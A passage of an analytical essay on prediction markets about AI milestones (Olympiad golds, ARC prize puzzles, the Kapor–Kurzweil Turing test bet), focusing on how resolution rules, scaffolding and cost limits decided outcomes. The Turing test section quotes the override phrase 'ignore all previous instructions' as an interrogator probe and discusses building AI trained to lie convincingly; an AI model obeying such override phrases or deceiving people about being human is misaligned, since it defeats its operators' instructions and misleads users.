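1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour above a correct final answer.
2. It reviews and improves the solution, with a fresh allowance of tokens.
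3. With a different prompt, it acts as a strict grader and lists errors and gaps.
4. It checks the list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It corrects the proof and returns to step 3.

The program accepted a proof only if it passed the grading step five times. The model had no web search, code or other tools.

The hints were one sentence each. Huang and Yang added "Let us try to solve the problem by induction" after the statement of Problem 1, and suggested analytic geometry, which means working with coordinates, after Problem 2. They disclosed the hints in a footnote and argued that both methods are standard and that a larger system would have assigned part of its effort to each, so the hints mainly saved computing.

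Lovre was right to object to the hints, because choosing the right method, even a common one, is part of solving a problem. Without Problems 1 and 2, the paper had three unaided solutions, worth 21 points. The complaint about 20 samples is much weaker. The samples were for Problem 3, and MathArena, whose evaluation Lovre considered fair, had let each model draft 32 solutions and select the best.

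Later versions of the paper also weakened the objection to the hints. Huang and Yang deleted the two sentences without changing the code and still got complete proofs of both problems, though this took more computation. They then solved the same five problems without hints using Grok 4 and GPT-5, but none of the three models solved Problem 6.

The International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, took place after the researchers had published their code, so it was a better test of whether they had tuned their method to problems they already knew. Huang and Yang report that MathArena ran the code on the contest's problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro and got 94.5% of the marks, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. The model alone got 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd.

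Lovre had written that a prompting strategy devised without knowing the solutions could rarely close a gap as large as the one in MathArena's results. The later evidence suggests this was wrong. The NO ruling is easier to defend, since the paper Lovre was shown did rely on hints. But Lovre could have waited. In the market's description, Lovre had promised to seek community consensus if it was unclear whether a solution counted, but resolved the market before discussing the paper. The promise to follow Chen's market where possible did not help, because an AI that led to a YES there also had to meet Lovre's access rule.

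Lovre set two conditions for admitting an error and paying every YES bettor twice what they would have won. First, someone had to find a prompting strategy that took one of the existing models to gold on the 2025 problems. Second, exactly the same strategy had to take those models to gold or nearly gold in 2026. The hint-free proofs arguably meet the first condition. Testing the second requires running the 2025 models, with the same scaffolding, on the 2026 problems.

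Tests of newer models cannot trigger the refund, but they show how much scaffolding can raise scores. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports results for five models on the 2026 problems, each run in its provider's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a scaffold that was the same for all of them. With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both set-ups. Even with AutoFyn, the other models never solved Problem 3, which they attempted 18 times across the two set-ups.

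### Whether new scaffolding makes a new model

RichBran's market required a model "published" before the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified, but Huang and Yang's scaffolding came out afterwards. This raised the question of whether the scaffolding also had to be published before the contest, which Lovre had not needed to settle.

In the comments on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, the trader LeonLinuxlu, who admitted having a stake in the outcome, argued that the new scaffolding should disqualify the result. LeonLinuxlu also noted the hints and the lack of any mention of time limits. The timing point was less serious here than in jack's market, because RichBran also accepted "equivalent performance" on the problems after their release and listed academic papers as possible evidence.

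The price on Manifold was 12% with nine traders before the contest and 5% with 19 after the paper appeared, so the traders following the market expected NO. The hint-free proofs would have made the outcome harder to judge, because the only remaining doubts would have been about timing and whether an old model with new scaffolding still counted as the old model.

Another creator avoided the problem by allowing any scaffolding in *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?*, which also dropped the requirement that the model be available before the contest. The market traded at 91% at some point before its closing date of 2 January 2026.

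### The Polymarket question

Polymarket's question had the broadest title of the four but some of the narrowest rules, which Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?* reproduces. Under the first sentence of the rules, the market resolves YES if "any AI" gets a gold medal by the end of 2025. The rules then list two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and the market resolves YES if either one demonstrates that an AI has won its challenge or prize.

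OpenAI's and Google's scores could satisfy the first sentence of the rules, but not the requirement about who had to confirm the win, which decided the outcome. The Grand Challenge required a model to be released as open source before the contest, which neither company had done, and neither had won the AIMO Prize.

Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, lists 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. In the latest trades it shows, NO shares sold for 99.9 cents and YES shares for 0.1 cents. Those prices mean the market almost certainly settled NO, though the trades do not record the final payout.

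Some Manifold users noticed the effect of such rules well before the contest. In the spring of 2025, one commented under jack's market that "money markets" put the chance of gold at 30%, compared with 70% on Manifold. Another replied that those markets were probably about an open-source AI. If so, the prices did not conflict, and a trader who bought YES at 30 cents because of Manifold's 70% price was betting on a different question.

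### What a tie paid

In two smaller markets, traders bet on whether Google would beat OpenAI at the 2025 contest. If the companies tied, one market would resolve to 50% and the other to NO. Manifold's *Google beats OpenAI in the IMO 2025?* shows the first at 48% and the second at 2%.

Those two prices are enough to work out what traders expected. Let $w$ be the probability that Google wins and $t$ the probability of a tie. The second market pays only if Google wins, so $w = 0.02$. The first also pays half for a tie:

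$$w+\frac{t}{2}=0.48, \quad\text{so}\quad t=0.92$$

Traders were giving a tie a 92% chance, which suggests they had already seen at least one of the scores. Both companies scored 35. Under the stated rules, 100 YES shares would pay Ṁ50 in the first market and nothing in the second.

### Perfect scores in 2026

After the 2025 contest, a perfect score was the obvious next target. Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* was a market on whether any AI would get one in 2026, and it was priced at 62% around spring 2026. One commenter found it odd that the price had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year.

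A related Manifold market, *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?*, required the model to be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that define it. In the summer of 2025, the market was priced at 46% and had one line of criteria, "all questions right & all points received". The creator later added more rules. The AI had to keep to the students' time limit and stay off the internet, but it could write formal proofs. Only the model had to be open, so a company could keep its scaffolding private.

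By then an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, had reached gold standard on the 2025 problems. Willison (2025) described it in November in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*. The market was at 43% in the spring of 2026. An open-weight model with a perfect score would satisfy both markets, so the two prices imply that if any AI got a perfect score, there was about a 70% chance (43/62) that an open-weight one would.

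At the contest in Shanghai in July 2026, two Chinese companies' systems, Huawei's Celia and social media company RedNote's dots-note-3.0, scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 students did as well, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had finished. Their systems worked to a set time limit without human help, and the companies sent the solutions to the organisers for marking.

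RedNote's result looked like the one that could settle the open-weight market, but the company published weights on 14 August, two weeks after the market closed on 31 July. On 22 July, Richard Chen (2026) had reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote would release the model "in the near future". Dots studio's release page, *dots3-note Preview*, describes that release as the first open-weight model in its family.

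RedNote had also earned the score with a separate branch of the model rather than the published version, and had run that branch inside a private system that repeatedly wrote and checked proofs, as DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out. The market's rules allowed the private system but still required the branch to be open.

The better case for YES was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to Kimi K3 and three other AI systems and reported that all four scored 42. In October, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had solved formal versions of all six problems with scaffolding. It is unclear how the creator ruled. The rules required "all points received" without saying who had to award them, so Das's test could count if the weights were public in time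 and the model had kept to the time limit. If the creator wanted the organisers' marks, the market would have had to resolve NO.

A score can depend on who grades the proofs. Nemotron, an open system from Nvidia, officially entered the 2026 contest and scored 30, one point above the cut-off for gold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two AI graders had given its proofs about 32. They had been too generous on Problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders gave one point each. Nemotron's other four solutions earned 28 points, so it needed at least one of those partial-credit points to reach gold. The same performance would have fallen short under Christiano's 2025 rule, which excluded partial credit.

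Polymarket ran its question again in 2026 with the same two resolution sources, as Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows. YES traded at 82 cents in June, when the market had 99 traders. Orrery's *The market moved* reported a price of 57 cents in late July, after the perfect scores. The fall may mean little in such a small market, but traders did not treat two officially marked perfect scores as enough for a YES.

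## The ARC prize markets: passing the test without winning the prize

Polymarket's Olympiad question paid out only if an AI won one of two named prizes. Manifold's best-known markets on the ARC puzzles had a similar condition. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on them, above the 85% required for the contest's Grand Prize. OpenAI won nothing because the prize was only for teams that published their code and kept to a small computing budget. Nobody met those conditions until late 2026, and by then the organisers had moved the contest to harder puzzles.

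### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and then one more "before" grid. The solver has to produce the missing "after". Software receives the grids as digits, with one digit for each colour. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, easier than most real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

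$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\3&3&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}5&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&7\\0&0&0\\0&4&0\end{pmatrix}\to\;?$$

Each coloured cell spreads along its row, so the answer has 7s across the top, an empty middle row and 4s across the bottom. Under the scoring rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system submits two answers and gets credit if either has every cell right.

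### The prize

ARC Prize, a non-profit, launched its yearly contest in June 2024 on Kaggle, a site that hosts programming competitions. The Grand Prize was $600,000 in 2024 and $700,000 in 2025. To win it under the 2025 rules (ARC Prize, 2025), a team had to score at least 85% on the private evaluation set, which the organisers keep hidden. Its program could use about $50 of computing, double the 2024 allowance, and had no internet access, which excluded GPT, Claude and every other model that runs on its owner's servers. The team also had to publish its code for anyone to reuse, and from 2025 it had to do so before learning its final score.

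The 85% threshold was somewhat arbitrary. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that she wasn't sure where it came from, though she linked it to the 84% in a New York University study. The organisers said 85% was high enough to count the test as solved and low enough to allow for its flaws.

Commercial models had a separate leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, with no prize. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that this leaderboard allowed internet access and much more computing power, and used a different set of 100 "semi-private" puzzles so that the prize puzzles could not leak. The spending limit was $10,000. Anyone could also download a public set of 400 puzzles. A quoted ARC score could therefore refer to any of three sets of puzzles, under either of two sets of rules.

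### Pfau's markets

The Manifold user Jacob Pfau opened one market on whether anyone would claim the Grand Prize in 2024 and another on whether anyone would by the end of 2025. Nobody had won the Grand Prize when the 2024 contest ended, so the first market could not resolve YES. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, chose not to publish its code, so first place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%.

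The second market, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, required a score of at least 85% on the private set. Pfau promised that "this question will not change" if the organisers changed the requirements in 2025, and that the required score would stay at 85%.

The price was about 49% in mid-December 2024, days before OpenAI announced o3. That was reasonable if the puzzles stayed the same. The best score had risen more than 22 points in five months, and at that pace it would pass 85% by the following summer. In the comments, traders had been sharing a new paper on test-time training, in which a model trains further on each puzzle's examples before answering. The paper reported 61.9% on the public puzzles, about the average human score, and one comment shows a YES purchase at 54%. But ARC Prize had already said it intended to launch a new version of the test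 with the 2025 contest. One commenter hoped the organisers had warned contestants in the fine print, since a switch would be unfair to people who had put so much work into the old version.

Some traders had been much more confident. The comments mention a limit order to buy Ṁ50,000 of YES at 75%, apparently placed by a user called mckiev. Another user, tempted by the offer, asked mckiev why anyone would expect 85% when the best score was 30%. Mckiev replied, "Vibes based for the most part", but added that the tasks looked easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and beating the test would bring status.

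The 30% price places the exchange around the middle of 2024. The order can't still have been open in December, when the price was 49%, because an order to buy YES at up to 75% would have executed at once. Either mckiev cancelled it or other traders filled it. To fill it, they would have paid about Ṁ16,700 for 66,700 NO shares, and they would have made a profit of Ṁ50,000 if the market resolved NO.

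### What o3 scored and what it cost

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize published its test results for the model the same day in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle in one setting and 1,024 in the other, which used about 172 times as much computing power.

| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost now listed |
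|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $66,772 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $760,000 |

GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier in 2024. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough but did not consider it artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

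The costs are less certain than the scores, because o3 had no public price in December 2024. ARC Prize estimated them from the prices of other OpenAI models and later revised them twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original figure for the 82.8% run as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. The listed $66,772 is ten times the original figure. It seems to date from the first revision, in March 2025, since the run's 111 million tokens would cost only about $8,900 at the $80 per million that ARC Prize adopted in December 2025.

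These price revisions matter for any market with a cost limit. The 75.7% run used 33.5 million tokens, which cost about $2,000 at the original price and about $20,000 at the March 2025 price, twice the leaderboard's limit. At the current price, the run is under the limit again. The 87.5% run is far over the limit at all of these prices, and would have cost more than $340,000 even at the original one. High-compute o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle to solve the same kind of task.

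### One result, three questions

*By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of trading. The title refers to an AI reaching 85% on Chollet's puzzles and does not mention a prize, published code or a budget. The question resolved to 20 December 2024, the day of the o3 announcement. That was about a year and a half before the forecasters' median date of 8 July 2026, and also before June 2025, the early end of their middle range. Only four people had made forecasts, though, so this is weak evidence about what forecasters in general believed.

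o3 could not settle Pfau's market. OpenAI had not published the model, had run it far over the contest's budget and had taken the test on the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize had planned for this at the start: if someone beat the test privately, the prize would stay open until someone reproduced the work openly. A trader who ignored the title and relied only on the description's line about 85% still needed a score on the private set.

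Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the test himself, opened the third Manifold question, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*. It was a version of Pfau's question that allowed closed models, with separate answers for the start of 2025, 2026, 2028 and 2030. A week after the contest began, a widely shared thread reported that Greenblatt had reached 51% using GPT-4o. ARC Prize's year-end tables list his scores as 43% on the semi-private puzzles and 42% on the public ones.

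Greenblatt wrote he would apply a cost limit "roughly in line" with the leaderboard's $10,000, but said he did not know how this should work for a private model with no known price, which was o3's situation. He would count a result from the day someone first reported it, and would exclude any method whose semi-private score suggested it had merely fitted the public puzzles.

o3's 91.5% on the public set was well above 85%, so a trader who saw only the headline had good reason to buy YES for the start of 2025. But that run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cheaper run scored 82.8%, about nine puzzles short out of 400. One trader sold Ṁ477 of YES on that answer, remarking on how close o3 had come and regretting "trading too fast before reading the fine print". Roughly three months later another user suggested to Greenblatt that the answer should be NO, since the passing run was well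 over the limit, and it did resolve NO.

The answer for the start of 2026 traded at 91% around mid-2025 and at 82% late that year. These prices were much higher than those in Pfau's market at the time, although both questions were about scoring 85% on the first version of the puzzles. Most of the difference reflects how much traders thought the prize's conditions reduced the chance of success.

### New puzzles and a new title

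ARC Prize had good reasons to replace the test. The private set had only 100 puzzles and had not changed since 2019. Teams had submitted about 10,000 entries against it, so some of the improvement might have come from tuning programs to that set. By 2020, teams using some form of brute-force search had, between them, solved 49% of the puzzles. By December 2024, an ensemble of many of the contest's low-compute programs could score 81% on the private set.

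The new version, ARC-AGI-2, came out on 24 March 2025. The format and the 85% threshold stayed the same, but the puzzles were much harder for AI. Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that o3 might score under 30% even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without practice.

Pfau had promised to keep the threshold at 85% whatever the organisers did, but they changed the puzzles instead of the threshold. His title referred to the Grand Prize, which now depended on ARC-AGI-2, and his description referred to Chollet's corpus, which could mean either version. By about the time ARC-AGI-2 launched, the words "v1, 2024 dataset" had been added to the title. This reading was closest to the promise, since anyone who had bought YES in 2024 had bet on the old puzzles.

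The change did not help YES holders much. Manifold listed the retitled market at 29%, down from 49%, and a separate market, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, at 12%. The second market's description specified the new puzzles, so traders thought success on the old ones was more likely, but still improbable. One likely reason for the low odds is that the contest no longer used the old puzzles, so a team whose program could score 85% on the old private set had no official contest in which to prove it and could not win the $700,000 prize by doing so.

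The retitled market fell to 21% and then to around 10%. At one point in 2025, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* listed it at 9%, next to a market that gave a 99% chance that a language model would report more than 50% on ARC that year. The retitled market's last known price is 7%. It almost certainly resolved NO. ARC Prize reported in December that nobody had claimed the Grand Prize, and the best of the open-source results it highlighted for 2025 scored only 52% on the old puzzles.

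### "50% or more" on ARC-AGI-2

In 2025 traders could also bet on a lower target. A user called Bayesian ran a market on whether the winner of the contest's top-score prize would score at least 50%. For much of the year its title was "ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?", which could easily be read as the top score by any AI. The title later became *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*.

After trading had begun, a trader called bens commented that the title and description did not seem to match, since a big laboratory's next model might do far better than anything eligible for the prize. Bayesian, who would decide the outcome, replied that the prize appeared to go to the best open-source entry within the $50 computing limit, then added "I could be wrong lemme see". Another user linked to the contest rules and confirmed that the limit was strict. bens then asked whether the market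 depended on a score under those conditions, and not on whether any laboratory could reach 50% under any conditions. Bayesian said yes, provided that this understanding of the prize was right.

The confusion continued after that exchange. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, someone posted the news in the thread, and a trader called Usaar33 asked what commercial models had to do with the market. The person who posted it had assumed that Bayesian had seen something relevant in GPT-5, but could find no big improvement on the contest's leaderboard. A trader who had bought YES in a similar market became suspicious when the price didn't move after xAI's Grok 4 did well, then read the rules and sold at a loss.

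Even traders who understood the rules priced the markets inconsistently. A companion market split the winning score into ten-point ranges, and the prices of the five ranges from 50% upwards added up to 25.5%. Bayesian's market, which depended on the same score, stood at 16% on the same page. Someone could have bought NO in the high ranges and YES in Bayesian's market and come out ahead on average if either price was right. The companion market had only 29 traders, so there may have been too little mana to gain for anyone to bother.

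It was also too optimistic. The expected score was 41.5% at that point, and the range from 20% to 30% was priced at 23%. On 5 December, ARC Prize (2025) announced that a team called NVARC had won with 24.03%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes NVARC's method as building on the ARChitects' winning entry from 2024, combining test-time training with large numbers of artificial practice puzzles. Bayesian's market resolved NO the same day.

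By then the start-up Poetiq had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 with a program that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. ARC Prize verified a score of 54% at about $30 per puzzle, 150 times NVARC's cost. The best commercial model on its own, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Before the end of the month Poetiq reported 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A trader who correctly predicted that AI would pass 50% in 2025 still lost the bet, much as buyers in Lovre's Olympiad market lost because of its access rule.

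The prize's conditions had a practical purpose. ARC Prize had noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names for ARC's digits in its reasoning, green for 3 and magenta for 6, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training and that this may have helped, but said it could not tell how much. The hidden prize set doesn't fully solve this problem, because its puzzles resemble the public ones and contestants train on those too. But a small budget makes it harder to reach a high score through sheer computing power, and published code lets other people see what produced the score.

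### The prize falls in December 2026

Open systems caught up a year later. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen won the first ARC Grand Prize. The figures for commercial models in the last row below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

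| When | Version | Best contest score, private set | Best score with a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% (53.5% with published code) | 87.5%, o3 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | 54%, Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's program |
| Late 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |

The scores in the two columns come from different puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The gap was about 30 points in each of the first two years and had nearly closed by the third.

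Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* should therefore resolve YES. The price had been as low as 30% in 2025 and as high as 55%, and the last known figure, from around the spring of 2026, was 45%. A trader using an automated account bet on NO that spring and put the true chance at about 12%, reasoning that the best open system had scored 24%, 61 points short of the winning score with eight months to go, and that even the best commercial model had scored only about 77%. The trader also took the organisers' work on a third version of the test as a sign that they did not expect anyone to win on the second.

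The forecast of scores was wrong, and the argument also left out a change in the rules. Because 2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, ARC Prize had decided to give the Grand Prize to the top score whatever it was, with a separate bonus for reaching 85%. The market's description was not quite consistent about such a change. The primary rule required a winning score of at least 85%. A later clause provided that, if the threshold changed, the deciding event would be the first payment of the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize, or the first binding public commitment to pay it.

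Chen's 91.25% met both the primary rule and the later clause, so the creator does not have to choose between them. If the winner had scored 60%, NO holders could have cited the primary rule and YES holders the later clause. A YES holder could also have argued in March 2026 that the market should resolve immediately, since the new rules described the top-score award as guaranteed. If traders had been sure of that reading, the price would have been far above 45%, so most had either not noticed the change or expected the creator to insist on 85%.

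A system has again passed the test without winning the prize, this time on the third version. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with what ARC Prize (2026) describes as video-game-like environments, in which a system must discover the goal itself. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% with the standard set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. The best contest entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

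## The Turing test markets: a milestone that needs someone to run the test

Two of Manifold's best-known AI markets depend on the Turing test. The Olympiad and the ARC contest take place every year regardless of any bets, but the only scheduled Turing test is in 2029, when a foundation is due to hold it to settle a bet.

In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. Turing did not specify how long the conversation should last or who should judge it, so organisers can make the test almost as easy or as hard as they like. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed by fooling 33% of its judges in five-minute chats. The Daily Dot asked whether Mitchell Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,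 now owed the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000. Kurzweil didn't claim the money. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

### The terms of the bet

In 2002, Kapor bet Kurzweil through the Long Now Foundation that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

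In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor argued that most of what people know about having a body, senses and feelings is never written down, so a machine that learned by reading would lack it and a smart judge could expose the gap. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and researchers to work out how the brain functions. He thought no set of tricks could pass a well-designed test without human-level intelligence. The language models of the 2020s learned mostly from text, the method Kapor expected to fail, so a pass by one of them would refute his argument as well as lose him the bet.

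The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, work like this:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on a committee and agree on a third member. The committee picks three judges and three "foils", people whom the judges do not know and who compete against the computer.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial.
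3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
4. The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank is no lower than that of at least two foils.

A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules do not say how many of them the computer must pass. This could decide the bet. Suppose an AI is truly indistinguishable from the foils, so each judge ranks the candidates at random and calls only the lowest one a machine. At least two judges will then call the AI human 84% of the time, but it will meet the ranking condition only 9 times in 16, or about 56%. If the trials are independent, its chances of passing at least one of three, at least two, and all three are

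$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{16}\right)^3\approx 0.92,\qquad 3\left(\tfrac{9}{16}\right)^2-2\left(\tfrac{9}{16}\right)^3\approx 0.59,\qquad \left(\tfrac{9}{16}\right)^3\approx 0.18$$

So a machine that imitated a human perfectly could be very likely or very unlikely to pass, depending on a detail left to a committee that includes a member from each side.

Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a session before 2029. A committee member who calls one has to find the money for it, and the foundation can decline to hold more than two early sessions. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins, even if nobody has held a test.

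### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

The test behind the best-known recent claim of a pass was much closer in length to the Reading test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that supplies paid participants. They ran the study on the students first, then repeated it on the Prolific group.

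Each interrogator used a split screen to message two "witnesses" at once, one human and one AI, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the human. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

The AI witnesses included two recent language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen told both to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games they also gave them a persona: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison they included an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the AI as the human this often:

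| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed would pick the AI as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than that in both groups, so people found it more convincing than the real humans. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not simply guessing, though nearly a quarter of them still chose a sixty-year-old program over a real person.

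The interrogators didn't press very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either.

Within days, traders were discussing the paper under Manifold's *AGI When?* market, which also depends on a demanding Turing test. One bought Ṁ150 of YES on the earliest remaining year, noting that the criteria called for interviews of two hours or more but calling the result strong evidence that AI could pass the full test now or very soon. Another had played the game online and was unimpressed by the participants, since anyone who picks the AI as the human more than half the time would do better by choosing at random. A third took "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, human foils with science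 doctorates and hours for each interview.

That third description is stricter than the bet, whose rules require neither experts nor doctorates. The point about time is much stronger. A judge in the bet has two hours with each candidate, about 48 times as long as an interrogator in the study, who had five minutes to split between two. The study shows that a language model can imitate a stranger for a handful of messages. It gives little idea of how the same model would do against someone who had hours to catch it out.

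### Reeves's market and the Metaculus forecast

Daniel Reeves runs Manifold's main market on the bet, where traders predict whether AI will pass "the Longbets version" of the test by the end of 2029. The price was 58% in early April 2025, about a week after the GPT-4.5 paper came out. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists it at 52% at another point that year. The latest datable price is 54%, from June 2026, when the market had 985 traders, according to Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*.

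These are only three observations, and the price may have moved a lot between them. But between the first and the last, AI systems won the two Olympiad golds and commercial models beat the second ARC test, and the price still ended slightly lower. Traders may have thought that something other than AI's intelligence was preventing a YES resolution.

Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability around 30 points higher. Matthew Barnett asked them about the same bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and in October 2025 the forecast was 85%, with 525 people taking part.

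Distrust of Reeves as a judge can't explain much of the gap between his market and Metaculus. A smaller market on the same bet, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, is resolved by Manifold itself, and resolves YES only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. It had only 63 traders, but its price around July 2025 was 60%, much closer to Reeves's market than to Metaculus.

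Lock-up may have kept some people who agreed with Metaculus from buying YES. Or the two groups may have been answering different questions. A forecaster thinking mainly about whether AI will be capable of passing can easily reach 85%. A trader has to multiply that by the probability that the foundation holds the session, someone enters a suitable machine and the committee's detailed rules give it a fair chance. If traders had also put capability at 85%, a price of 54% would mean they gave those other conditions a combined probability of about 64%.

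The forecast on a second Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), suggests that the 85% was too high. In October 2025, forecasters expected an AI to pass that test around 10 May 2029, with a middle range from November 2026 to October 2033. If that range covers the middle half of the probability, as Metaculus ranges usually do, the chance of a pass before 2030 is roughly 55%, almost the same as the price on Manifold. The tests aren't identical, and only 175 people forecast the second one. But the bet's test seems unlikely to be so much easier to pass, since Kapor helps choose the people who run it. The two Metaculus forecasts seem to differ from each other about as much as the first differs from Manifold's price.

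### Will anyone build a machine that can pass?

Many traders who doubted that an AI would pass soon questioned whether anyone would want to build one that could lie so well, rather than whether AI would be clever enough.

By about autumn 2024, a trader on Manifold had argued that a judge could spot an AI that was consistently truthful, or never vulgar, however intelligent it was, because developers train their models to behave better than people. The trader added that making an AI that could pass might even be foolish and dangerous. Someone replied that AGI, meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board, could pass by definition. That doesn't address the objection, which is about what developers will train an AI to do.

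Others applied the argument to the bet. One was sure that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as much as the test required, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. In 2026 another trader sold Ṁ163 of shares after deciding that Manifold's "AGI When?" was "fundamentally flawed". To this trader, it seemed to require somebody to bother running the test and somebody to build a deeply misaligned frontier model. The trader expected that the leading developers would not build one, so the answer would come years late, once a scrappier competitor had caught up.

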